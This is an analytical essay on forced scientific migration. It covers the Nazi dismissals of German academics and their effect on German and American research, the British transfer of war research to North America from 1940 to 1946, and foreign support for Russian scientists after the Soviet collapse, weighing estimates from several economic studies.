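The draft also puts the loss from the dismissals at 9,576 papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980, about a third of the affected departments' output, and the loss from the bombing at 1,028 papers, or about 6%. The dismissed scientists themselves account for only 1,181 of the papers lost through the dismissals, so on these figures most of that loss was papers that other people in those departments would have written.

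The scientists who lost their posts were much better than average. In physics they were 15% of the total, but their papers had received 64% of the citations. The 0.2 figure is therefore the effect of losing 10% of a department when those dismissed were often its best scientists. Losing a random 10% would probably have mattered less.

The purge also hit the strongest departments hardest. Ash notes in *Forced Migration and Scientific Change after 1933* that 50 émigré physicists came from only 15 institutions, which employed 65% of the university physicists in Germany, while 21 mostly smaller institutions had no émigré physicists. Because the strongest departments started near the top, some might have declined by 1980 even without the purge. Waldinger's results hold when he controls for the postwar occupation zones and competition from new universities, and when he excludes Austria and East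 Germany. But he has data for only two dates before the purge, 1926 and 1931, which are too few to establish a department's earlier trend with much confidence.

The bombing estimate may understate the harm. The departments that were later bombed had been gaining on the others between 1931 and 1940, and if that trend had continued, they would have been further ahead by 1950. Part of their later recovery could also be the same trend resuming.

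The total of 9,576 papers is the least certain number. It is too high if gifted scientists who would have joined a damaged department went to a spared one instead, since the comparison then counts the spared department's gain as part of the loss. But it may be too low, because spared departments recruited from the same badly trained students, and the comparison cannot detect a loss that all departments shared. Nobody knows which error is larger. The finding that losing scientists did more harm than losing buildings seems much safer than the total, because the two effects differ so much in how long they lasted.

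### American chemistry after the émigrés arrived

The best evidence on what a receiving country gained comes from patents. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) focuses on chemistry because patents are a good record of invention in that field. A 2013 draft by Moser and colleagues lists 535 chemists who held teaching posts at German and Austrian universities. The Nazi government dismissed 93 of them, of whom 26 later worked in the United States and 26 in Britain.

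The German and Austrian chemists had American patents in 166 of the US Patent Office's technology classes, and the émigrés to the United States had patents in 60 of those. Moser and colleagues compare how patenting by American inventors changed after 1933 in those 60 classes and in the other 106. German academics had been active in both groups, which matters because Americans may have been catching up with German chemistry generally. Comparing the 60 classes with all other technologies would have made that catching-up look like an effect of the émigrés.

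Patenting by Americans rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields than in other fields. This amounts to at least 75 extra patents per class each year, compared with an average of 241 in the other classes. The instrumental-variable estimate is 71%, or about 170 extra patents.

The second figure corrects for the possibility that the émigrés did not work in a random selection of fields. The instrument is the set of fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever they later went. The chemists had chosen those fields without knowing what would do well in America. The correction more than doubled the estimate, which suggests that the émigrés worked in fields with relatively poor prospects. It would have lowered the estimate if the United States had attracted the best refugees into booming fields.

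According to historical accounts, Oxford and Cambridge were keen to employ the most prominent refugees, and some chemists went to America only after failing to find work in Britain. Antisemitism kept refugees out of promising areas once they arrived. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, one of the founders of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. American universities took biochemists and physical chemists, but not organic chemists.

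The purge also weakened German research in the dismissed chemists' fields, so American companies that faced less German competition might have patented more in those fields even without the refugees. If so, the 71% estimate is too high, and the 31% estimate may be too, since the two sets of fields overlap. Moser and colleagues also report that the estimates shrink most when they allow each class to continue its own trend from before 1933. However, their year-by-year estimates are close to zero before 1933, as expected if the émigrés caused the increase. It is reasonable to believe the gain was substantial and to treat 71% with some suspicion.

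The gain came slowly and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the émigrés, who were 45 on average in 1933, were retiring. The extra patents came from people new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. American chemists already working in these fields did not become more productive. Many of the newcomers had links to the refugees. People who had shared a patent with an émigré became active in the émigré's field, especially after 1940, and so did people who had shared a patent with one of these co-inventors.

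Moser and colleagues conclude that the professors trained a group of younger Americans, who then trained others. This matches what happened to doctoral students in Germany. In both countries, the professors mattered much more to people at the start of their careers than to established scientists nearby.

Newcomers do not always bring such a gain. Soviet mathematicians who arrived in America in the 1990s displaced some American mathematicians, and Moser and colleagues mention that journal space and other resources were fixed in the short run. Chemistry in the 1940s had fewer such limits, because the Patent Office does not cap the number of patents and industry could employ chemists for whom universities had no room.

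Only 13 of the 26 émigré professors had American patents, 157 between them. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to 4,500 a year, although some patents are counted in more than one class. Thirteen professors and their students can hardly have produced that many. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors' fields are a proxy for a much broader movement of refugees, and they found that German chemists who had not yet become professors were active in the same fields. If so, the study measures the effect of a whole wave of immigrants, and dividing the patents by 26 would not give the value of rescuing one professor.

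### The claim that Hitler gave America its scientific lead

Popular accounts go much further than the patent study. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) connects America's position in postwar science with refugees such as John von Neumann, Hans Bethe and Leo Szilard. For Britain, according to Physics Today's review, Jean Medawar and David Pyke's book *Hitler's Gift* calls the rescue "a highly profitable venture" and says that 20 of some 2,600 rescued people became Nobel laureates. Lists like these can show that the refugees were brilliant, but not what would have happened in America or Britain without them.

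The Nobel Prize record seems to fit the claim that the refugees took Germany's scientific lead with them to the United States, but it doesn't prove it. Between 1901 and 1932 Germany won 33 of the 100 science prizes, Britain 18 and the United States 6, according to figures from the same book, quoted by Mal Warwick on Books. Von der Heyden and Heinze report in *Decline of German and rise of North-American hegemony in science* that Germans also dominated the nominations in physics and chemistry in the early 20th century, both as nominators and as nominees. After the war the United States was far ahead, and the refugees had moved there in between.

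But prizes often come decades after the work, and longer still after the laureate's education. MacLeod and Urquiola, in *Why Does the U.S. Have the Best Research Universities?*, therefore look at the universities where laureates studied or worked. By this measure, American universities had overtaken those of most countries decades before the Second World War. By 1920 they had more mentions in laureates' biographies than German universities did, according to *Explaining the Historical Rise of US Research Universities* (2021), an NBER summary of the same research. MacLeod and Urquiola trace the rise to reforms after the Civil War, when American colleges began to compete for donors, students and professors, and to reward research.

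Urquiola calls the measure imperfect, and it may favor America because the Nazis disrupted the careers of scientists trained in Germany. A student at Berlin in 1920 who would have done great work in 1940 might have been dead by then, or in exile, or teaching elementary classes in a foreign language. A student at Harvard in 1920 spent the same years in a rich country with growing research budgets. More of the Harvard students would then win prizes, and Harvard would get more mentions for 1920, even if the two universities had been equally good at the time. So 1920 is probably too early. Still, the United States clearly had a large, well-funded university system before 1933, or it could not have found posts for so many refugees.

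Waldinger does not support the strong version of the claim either. In the 2009 version of his study of colleagues, he writes that careful quantitative work, by Weinberg among others, found that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of scientific leadership from Germany to the United States. His later figures are compatible with this. A third of the affected departments' output was a severe loss for Germany, but America's output after the war depended mainly on the number of American scientists and their funding.

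Physics is the field most people have in mind, and the hardest to judge. Moser and colleagues left physicists out of their patent study because their work was often secret and they rarely patented it. Several of the most famous refugees worked on the atomic bomb, and a patent count would miss nearly all of that work. The physicists' effect on American science could have been much larger than the chemists', or smaller, since the United States already had good physicists of its own. Neither the patent study nor a list of famous refugees is enough to determine which.

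The refugees probably strengthened a lead that the United States was already building and brought it forward by some years, at least in chemistry. The universities that took them in also contributed to that lead, so the dismissals alone do not explain it.

### Gains and losses for science as a whole

Nobody can subtract the German loss from the American gain, because the loss is measured in papers in three sciences and the gain in chemical patents. Neither measure includes the refugees' work in Britain, Turkey or Palestine. The loss to mathematics is clearer at Göttingen, where the young mathematicians who stayed after 1933 had worse careers. No student elsewhere can have received exactly the training they missed, however much Courant's new students in New York gained. But when a good young scientist avoided a damaged department and joined another one, science may have lost very little.

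Estimates of Germany's losses also usually include work that might never have been done there. The historian Ash criticizes treating the émigrés' later prizes as an exact measure of what Germany lost. Many émigrés changed their subjects after leaving to suit new colleagues and circumstances, and some had careers that the smaller, more restrictive universities of Central Europe would not have offered them. Ash also notes that German universities often found successors for the people they had dismissed, and that much of the successors' work was real science.

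Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* uses a list of German-born winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics to trace the exodus's long-term effects. The list includes Arno Penzias, who won in 1978 but had left Munich as a child and learned his physics in New York. Germany lost him, but we cannot know whether he would have become a physicist there or what he would have discovered.

Ash's argument also counts against simple claims of gain. If the refugees' achievements depended on where they ended up, so did their failures, and the doctors who entered Britain as domestic servants never had the chance to do the work they might have done. Science as a whole very probably lost in the 1930s and 1940s, while hundreds of trained people were looking for work, waiting for visas or held in internment camps. By the 1960s the émigrés' students were producing a great deal of work that would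 not otherwise have existed in that form, but nobody knows whether it made up for the earlier loss.

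## 1940–1946: moving British war research to North America

In 1940 the British government began sending entire research programs that were still under way to North America, whereas the scholars dismissed in Germany had had to find posts abroad one at a time. The danger came from the war rather than from Britain's own government. German bombers could reach the laboratories, an invasion seemed possible, and Britain was giving other weapons priority for factories and skilled workers.

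### The Tizard Mission

In September 1940 Henry Tizard, a scientist who advised the British government on air defense, led a small team to Washington. They brought a metal box of papers on radar, jet engines, explosives and the possibility of an atomic bomb. They also brought a cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful radio waves of very short wavelength. Radar finds aircraft and ships by bouncing radio waves off them, and short waves allow the equipment to be small enough to fit in an aircraft. The Americans had built an experimental radar that worked at a wavelength of 10 centimeters, but its transmitter was too weak to be much use. The magnetron produced about 10 kilowatts at that wavelength.

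Prime Minister Winston Churchill had been reluctant to hand over secrets unless Britain got "something very definite in return" (Lee, 2022, *Crucial?*). But France had fallen in June, the United States was still neutral, and Britain could not make enough of the new equipment itself. Tizard thought the quickest way to get American factories working on it was to give the information away, and Churchill eventually let him. The Americans did not share everything in return. President Roosevelt refused to release a prized bombsight, so Tizard asked for its outside dimensions to ensure that British bombers would have room for it if Roosevelt changed his mind.

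Bell Telephone made the first 30 American magnetrons that October and more than a million by the end of the war. The same month, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened its Radiation Laboratory to develop microwave radar. The laboratory grew from about 30 staff to nearly 4,000 by August 1945. *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* (Brittain, 1985) credits the laboratory's scientists and engineers with building magnetrons into more than 100 radar systems. *How Tizard Mission paved way for MIT research* (MIT News) traces the university's rise as a center of federally funded research to the mission.

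Britain gave up very little to get all this, because the mission copied the work rather than moving it. The company that made the magnetron sent one of its 12 prototypes, and British radar research continued at home.

### How Britain lost its lead on the bomb

The magnetron's inventors worked at the University of Birmingham. So did Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Jewish physicists from Austria and Germany who had come to Britain after Hitler took power. Officials kept them out of the secret radar work as enemy aliens, but they were free to think about uranium, which hardly anyone in the government expected to matter during the war.

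An atomic bomb would need uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a kilogram might be enough, when most physicists assumed a bomb would take tons. The government set up a group of senior scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check. The committee paid for research at four universities and a chemical company. In July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible with roughly 11 kilograms, and it hoped to have one by the end of 1943.

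Churchill approved the project within weeks, which made Britain the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. The new organization took the cover name Tube Alloys. Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, flew to the United States in August and, without official authority, told leading American physicists what the committee had found. On October 11 Roosevelt proposed to Churchill that the two countries coordinate the work or even run it jointly.

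Villa, in *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*, found that the offer was more generous than earlier historians had realized. The American who carried the letter said the United States would pay for the research and development. Roosevelt and his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had also agreed that Canada was the best place for the work, partly because the United States was not yet at war. Churchill took two months to send a noncommittal answer.

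Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had already told him that Britain should build the plant itself, because whoever owned it could dictate terms to everyone else. However much Cherwell trusted a neighbor, he was "very much averse" to putting himself completely at that neighbor's mercy. He was right about the danger, but Britain could not follow his advice. A year after the MAUD report, it lacked the steel and skilled men for even a pilot separation plant, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset."

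Churchill proposed an equal partnership to Roosevelt in June 1942. They agreed to share information freely, but the International Churchill Society (2013) notes that nobody put the agreement in writing. When Anderson sent detailed proposals in August, the US Army was taking over the American project, and the Americans believed they could manage alone. In December James Conant, the Harvard president who had been choosy about refugee scientists, urged Bush to effectively end the partnership. In January 1943 the Americans limited the exchange to subjects on which British or Canadian help would be useful to them. The following month Churchill complained, in a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, that the Americans still wanted reports on British experiments while refusing to share any information about their own.

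### The Montreal Laboratory

One British team had just moved to Canada when the exchange broke down. Its leader, Hans Halban, had escaped from France in 1940 with other scientists and about 180 kilograms of heavy water, almost the only significant stock in the world. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and can control the speed of a nuclear reaction. Halban's group had continued its work at Cambridge, but it was designing a reactor, and British officials thought it had already done all it could for the bomb. At the end of 1942, they moved it to a laboratory in Montreal run jointly with Canada's National Research Council. Villa shows that Britain also hoped to use Canada as a base for getting American materials.

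This made the laboratory dependent on the Americans almost at once. Its heavy water was to come from a plant in British Columbia for which the United States was paying $2.8 million. Bush was willing to let Montreal have the first year's output, but he threatened to withhold help if Britain would not accept the American rules on information. Anderson stopped the Montreal scientists from exchanging information during visits to American laboratories.

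Canada's uranium gave it less bargaining power than its ministers supposed. By December 1943 Canadian mines had produced 690 tons of ore for the Allies, compared with 2,000 tons from Colorado and 6,500 tons of richer ore from the Belgian Congo. Villa calculates that losing the Canadian ore would have reduced the American supply by 10–15%. Britain was in a weak position to complain of unfairness, because it had earlier persuaded the Free French to hand over their nuclear research in return for a promise of fair treatment, much like the one Bush was now offering Britain.

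### The Quebec Agreement

By 1943 the British had worked out that their own bomb program could not produce results in time to affect the war in Europe. Churchill therefore needed American cooperation, and on August 19, 1943, he and Roosevelt signed an agreement in Quebec. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work.

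Britain made large concessions. Churchill gave up any postwar commercial interest in atomic energy beyond what the American president thought "fair and just". He also gave way on the invasion of Normandy, although the written agreement does not mention this. Lee says he accepted an American commander, and Villa says he accepted the Americans' timing.

The rules on information mattered most in the end. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943, text from Atomic Archive) let scientists exchange research freely only if they were working on the same part of the project, so a British scientist who was not working on plutonium had no right to learn about it. The committee would decide case by case what to share about designing and running large plants.

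When the exchange resumed, the British were astonished by what the Americans had done. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) compares the expected cost of the American project, already over a billion dollars, with British spending of about half a million pounds in 1943. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British side, concluded that Britain should give up the idea of a wartime project in England and send its scientists to America. Nearly all work in Britain on uranium-235 and bomb calculations stopped.

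About 35 British scientists joined a team at Berkeley that was separating uranium, and 19 went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Others worked briefly on a second method of separating uranium and had all left by the fall of 1944. At Los Alamos the Americans assigned the British to existing groups, but not to the ones that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

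Six of the 19 led groups. Frisch's group measured how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and Peierls ran a group on the theory of implosion. James Tuck suggested shaping the explosives like lenses to squeeze the plutonium evenly, and William Penney worked out how high above the ground the bombs should explode. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, testified that Peierls had arrived when no other competent senior theorist could be found without crippling some other part of the work, according to *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021). At least five of the 19 were refugees, including Frisch and Peierls, who had earlier been kept out of radar work because they were foreign.

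Historians disagree about how much the British contributed. The official American history called their technical and engineering contribution "practically nil", while a summary of Williams's *The impossible bomb* claims that Los Alamos would have failed without them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thanked the British for their "great contributions" in August 1945 but by 1963 remembered them only as helpful. Lee takes a middle view: the Americans would have built the bomb anyway but might not have had it ready by August 1945. This seems the most reasonable view, because the Americans had far more people and money, but the British had started them off and filled several difficult vacancies.

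### The end of the exchange

Roosevelt and Churchill had meant the partnership to outlast the war. In September 1944 they signed a document promising full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, until both countries agreed to end it. But Roosevelt told nobody in his government about it. After he died in April 1945, the responsible American officials did not have an authenticated copy.

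In November 1945 President Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation". Britain was planning reactors to make plutonium and asked for help building them. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its own atomic work during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, according to a State Department memorandum, Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. American officials also worried about putting plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack. The British had been shut out of the plutonium work at Los Alamos, so moving their scientists to North America had not given them the knowledge they were now requesting.

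Congress then wrote the refusal into law. Early drafts of the Atomic Energy Act would have allowed some exchange of information with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which had included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal Laboratory. A section of the bill called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information." The version Truman signed in August allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted nuclear data and made no exception for Britain. The administration had still not disclosed the Quebec Agreement to Congress.

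British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to documents they had been using freely. They could not even read their own reports (Piccolo 2023, *Los Alamos and the British Mission*). The last of them, Ernest Titterton, left on April 12, 1947.

Britain had made little use of the power it did have. The Quebec Agreement required its consent before the Americans used the bomb. In 1944, senior British officials wanted to discuss with Washington how to use the bomb and who should control it after the war. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes how Churchill rebuffed them. Britain then authorized the attacks on Japan.

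### What Britain and Canada kept

After the Act, the British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained at Los Alamos. Anthony French, one of the youngest members of the British team, had taken notes there on Enrico Fermi's lectures on neutron physics, and he wrote them up in England in 1947. Penney took charge of designing a British bomb after the cabinet secretly decided in January 1947 to build one. Britain tested it in October 1952, seven years after the first American test. The scientists had seen only parts of the American project, and Lee notes that they still had to work out how to produce the plutonium and make very precise components. It isn't clear how much longer the bomb would have taken without Los Alamos, but Fakley thinks the British program would have been very different.

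Canada kept a working laboratory. After the Quebec Agreement, John Cockcroft, a British physicist who had been on the Tizard Mission, took over the demoralized Montreal group and made it productive again. The group's first reactor started up at Chalk River, Ontario, on September 5, 1945, and was the first to operate outside the United States. A much more powerful research reactor followed. Canada later developed its own nuclear power plant design, which now supplies about 15% of the country's electricity.

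Britain also had uranium, and in July 1946 it agreed with the United States to split new ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American program ran short. The Americans reopened talks the next year, and in January 1948 Britain accepted a smaller share of the ore in return for information on nine subjects. It also gave up the Quebec Agreement, including its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own weapons and the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Washington. When the two sides compared their weapons, they found they had made very similar progress.

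### Whether Britain bargained badly

Lee considers the slow reply to Roosevelt in 1941 one of Churchill's more serious errors. Graham Farmelo, whose book Physics Today discusses in *Churchill's Bomb*, regards the Quebec Agreement as too little, too late. Brown blames the British more generally for overrating their scientific lead and ignoring the economic facts. On this view, Britain should have made a deal in 1941, when it knew more than the Americans and they were offering to pay.

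In a doctoral thesis that Lee discusses, Geoffrey Skinner argues that the United States wanted a monopoly as soon as the bomb looked credible, and that the 1946 Act only made this official. The fate of later promises partly supports him. Churchill obtained good terms from Roosevelt in 1944, but they were worthless within two years because they depended on one man and a secret paper. A promise made in 1941 might also have failed.

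The United States would have found it harder to shut Britain out of a joint plant in Canada. Congress could have stopped funding the plant, but it could not have barred British scientists from a site in Ontario. The Montreal group struggled while it depended on American materials, but it still had its reactor after 1946, when the British scientists from Los Alamos had lost access to their own reports.

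## 1991–1999: keeping scientists at work after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its scientists lost most of their state funding. The central budget had supplied about 97% of the money for Soviet science in the late 1980s, so they had almost no other source of support. Russian government spending on civilian science fell from 1.03% of gross national product in 1991 to 0.54% in 1992 and 0.32% in 1999, while the national product itself was shrinking (Dezhina and Graham, 2002, *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*).

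They estimate that federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold overall. Graham's later essay *Science in the New Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) says the whole science budget fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999. The larger figure may include military research, which had made up about three-quarters of the Soviet total and which the first reformers wanted to shrink.

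The new government regarded science as a luxury, and researchers' protests worried it much less than miners' strikes. Institute directors tried to keep paying salaries and almost stopped buying equipment. Even so, scientists' average pay soon ranked tenth among the eleven branches of the Russian economy.

### Emigrating, changing jobs and staying on without money

There is no reliable count of the scientists who emigrated. Russia's science ministry recorded about 2,000 researchers a year leaving permanently between 1991 and 1996. Other estimates, which include people on long contracts abroad, range from 7,000 to 40,000 for 1993–1996 alone. The economist Ina Ganguli (2014) cites census estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States during the 1990s. Many emigrants also stopped doing research. About 70% of the early emigrants, who were often well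 known abroad, continued their scientific careers, but only 20–40% of those who left in 1992 and 1993 did.

Many more people left science but stayed in Russia than emigrated. Dezhina and Graham quote one estimate of ten for every emigrant. By 1999 Russian research organizations had 45% of their 1990 staff. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) describes tens of thousands of people leaving their laboratories to work as traders and handymen.

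The staff figures also include people who had stopped doing research. Directors kept "ghost members" on the books who earned a living elsewhere, and rented out the empty rooms. By one anecdotal estimate, only about 10% of researchers worked full time in science. Others came to work but were not paid. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research center, killed himself after his staff had gone unpaid for more than five months, according to PONARS Eurasia.

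The young were especially likely to go. Between 1994 and 1998, the share of researchers in their thirties fell from 24% to 18%.

### Five hundred dollars for three papers

The first help from abroad was improvised. Russia had no banking system that could handle the transfers, so foreign scientists carried cash into the country and handed it out at conferences. The American Physical Society eventually gave 2,600 grants totaling $1.3 million, an average of $500 each.

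On December 9, 1992, the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years and created the International Science Foundation. Its first program gave $500 to any scientist in the former Soviet Union with at least three papers since 1988 in approved journals. Applicants had to sign a statement that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992, and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Every applicant who met the conditions got the money.

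Soros wanted to pay people quickly, so the foundation chose this rule, which avoided the committees that the rescue bodies of the 1930s had used to judge each applicant. The grants went out about four months after the announcement. Nobody checked afterwards whether the recipients had done any research. One chemist wrote to Soros that the money would be enough to "survive at least during a year in science." That was about right, since the average Russian wage in 1993 was around $26 a month.

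In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) used a regression discontinuity to compare scientists who narrowly met the three-paper rule with those who narrowly missed it. A physicist with two papers from 1992 and one from 1988 qualified for the grant, for example, but one whose oldest paper was from 1987 did not. Simply comparing recipients with other scientists would mostly have shown that people who publish a lot go on publishing. Ganguli found that the program, which reached over 28,000 scientists, more than doubled publications among people near the cutoff. It also kept more of them in science, and the effects lasted.

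Ganguli's 2011 draft of the study shows where such an estimate comes from. Scientists just above the cutoff published an average of 1.97 papers from 1994 to 1997, and those just below it published 1.65, a difference of 0.32. But many eligible scientists never applied, and some people who appear in the data as ineligible did get grants, partly because of errors in matching names. Only 26% of the upper group had a grant, compared with 11% of the lower group. Being above the cutoff therefore made the difference for about 15 people in every hundred. If those 15 account for the whole gap, each grant led to

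0.32 / 0.15 ≈ 2.1

extra papers. Ganguli's own estimate, which also allows for trends on each side of the cutoff, is 1.9 extra papers for 1994–1997. For 1998–2002 it is 2.9, although that figure is less certain.

Dividing by 0.15 also magnifies any error. Ganguli estimates that a grant made scientists about 40 percentage points more likely to be publishing in 1998–2002, which would mean roughly nine in ten recipients near the cutoff stayed in science. In the raw figures, 55% of the 543 people just above the cutoff were still publishing, compared with 50% of the 386 just below it. The grants very probably helped, but it is hard to be confident that they helped that much.

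In the draft, Ganguli reports that the grants did more to keep people in science outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer well-paid alternatives and fewer foreign donors. In Moscow, the grants had no significant effect on staying in science, but they seemed to reduce emigration by 32 percentage points among scientists who kept publishing. That estimate is hard to take literally, because only 10% of comparable scientists just below the cutoff emigrated nationwide. A 32-point fall would require a rate in Moscow more than three times as high.

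The foundation gave a further $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists to share among their research teams. Ganguli compared these team leaders with similar scientists who had scored slightly lower. The winners published about 8% more, but they were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive long enough to find a position abroad. However, the winners had published in more prominent journals, so they may have been more attractive to foreign universities anyway.

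The foundation's records did not name the junior members of winning teams, so Ganguli guessed who they were from lists of coauthors. The people Ganguli identified were about 12 percentage points more likely to stay in science until 1997, but not after that.

### Why the grants were so cheap

The 28,000 individual grants of $500 each came to $14 million, and the team grants added about $2 million. Together they were a small part of what Soros spent on the foundation. Dezhina and Graham put his spending at about $130 million, while Ganguli put it at over $250 million in a draft.

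The draft also estimates that a grant led to 4.8 extra papers between 1994 and 2002, at about $100 per paper, excluding the cost of running the program. The estimate applies only to scientists near the cutoff, who had published fairly little. The most productive recipients might have kept publishing without the money.

A rich country could not get research at that price. If a researcher there costs $100,000 a year, paying 28,000 of them for a year would cost $2.8 billion, and if each published 4.8 extra papers, each extra paper would cost about $21,000. The money would probably have less effect, because the Soviet state had already trained the scientists and equipped their laboratories, and then very little money was left to keep them working. Ganguli attributes the high returns to this shortage of funding relative to the number of skilled people. Where scientists can apply elsewhere, a grant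 often replaces money they would have found anyway, as seems to have happened to some extent in Moscow. If a rich country's government and its other funders all stopped paying at once, an emergency grant might again have a large effect, but salaries would still be high.

The recipients became less impressed over time. In 1995 almost a quarter of those surveyed thought the foundation's programs were preventing emigration. By 1998 nearly all thought it could not solve the problem and had at best delayed some departures. They pointed out that its grants lasted two years at most and were too small to buy expensive equipment. Their answers are compatible with the lasting effects Ganguli found, which were mainly on whether people stayed in research, since scientists could emigrate and still do that.

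### After Soros

Soros had always meant the foundation as a stopgap, and he cut it back after about three years because he did not want to support the region's science permanently. Gwynne reports in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that the foundation's main worry was that other donors had not followed with more permanent grants. In each of the previous two years, the foundation's money had equaled about 13% of Russian spending on basic research.

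Foreign money kept coming, but mostly through contracts. The foreign share of all Russian research spending rose from under 5% in 1995 to almost 17% in 1999, partly because the government's share was falling. Soros's emergency grants had let scientists carry on with whatever they were doing, whereas contracts paid for work that the customer wanted.

Russian nationalists and security agencies accused the foreign foundations of spying and of stealing secrets and intellectual property. Scientists and senior officials rejected these charges. A milder complaint, that foreigners were buying good research cheaply, has some basis. Around 2001, institutes paid the average researcher $60–90 a month, so a foreign grant of $200–600 a month was generous by Russian standards, though very cheap by American ones. The complaint applies better to commercial contracts than to the Soros grants, which required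 nothing in return. Even so, the scientists would probably not have been better off without foreign funding.

Soros gave $5 million to the US National Science Foundation, which led to the creation of the US Civilian Research and Development Foundation. The new foundation paid for joint projects between American and ex-Soviet scientists. In projects of this kind, about 80% of the money usually went to the Russian team. Such projects favored laboratories that were already strong and had foreign contacts, which widened the gap between those laboratories and the rest.

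In 1999, the Russian government finally delivered the full sum it had promised to science, and the number of researchers rose slightly. The recovery lasted long enough that Russia had many more scientists to lose when departures surged again after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Western governments also paid because they feared that people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would sell their knowledge to hostile states or terrorists. The fear had some basis. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Obolensk biological weapons institute, wrote in a memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

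The main response was the International Science and Technology Center, an intergovernmental body in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The Civilian Research and Development Foundation also aimed to give them peaceful work, but it supported civilian scientists as well.

The best evidence on whether this kind of aid worked is Ball and Gerber's survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, published in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. In a lecture summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, Ball said the figure was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not.

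Ball concluded that the programs worked, but grants may have gone to people who were less desperate to begin with. That concern is weaker because recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists with only Russian grants, who had also won a competition. The survey recorded what people said they might do rather than what they did, and the Center's own program paid for it. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so they could not question many of the nuclear scientists who worried Western governments most.

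Few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, according to Schweitzer. The reason may be the aid, patriotism, or a lack of offers. Keeping scientists in Russia did not guarantee that their knowledge stayed there. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe growing concern about foreigners training at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg.

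A separate US Department of Energy program for weapons scientists, started in 1994, shows how the two aims could conflict. Congressional auditors found that many of the people it paid were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, as Digges (2008) reported. The money was helping Russia and Ukraine train new scientists. This was a failure for a nonproliferation program, but Russian science was short of young scientists.

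### Soviet mathematicians in America

Mathematicians needed little equipment, so they could take most of their work with them. About 1,000 emigrated after the collapse, 336 of them to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) examines what happened to the American mathematicians already there.

Their method relies on the isolation of Soviet mathematics. The Soviet authorities had restricted travel, foreign publication and letters abroad for decades, and Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialize in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. An American who worked on integral equations faced many new competitors after 1992, while a statistician faced hardly any. Almost nobody had expected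 the Soviet Union to collapse, so neither had chosen a field with this in mind.

Borjas and Doran gave each of 29,392 American mathematicians a score for how closely their earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of fields. In simplified form, their equation is

papers(i, t) = a(i) + b(t) + f(experience(i, t)) + θ × after(t) × overlap(i) + e(i, t)

As in Waldinger's equation for German departments, a is the individual constant, b is the effect of the date and e is the unexplained remainder, here for mathematician i in year t. The term f allows for output changing over a career. The term after(t) is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before, while overlap(i) runs from 0 for someone whose mix of fields was unrelated to the Soviet one to 1 for a perfect match. The number of interest is θ, which is how much more yearly output changed from 1992 onwards for someone with complete overlap than for someone with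 none.

The estimate of θ is −0.13, which means that an American mathematician whose work overlapped completely with Soviet research would have published 0.13 fewer papers a year. From 1992 to 2008 this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American mathematician published in that time. But complete overlap is an extreme case, and the highest score among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63. Someone with a score of 0.5 would have lost about 1.1 papers, or a sixth of the average. A second measure of overlap gives a loss of only 0.8 papers even for the most exposed, and that estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. Citations, however, clearly fell on every measure.

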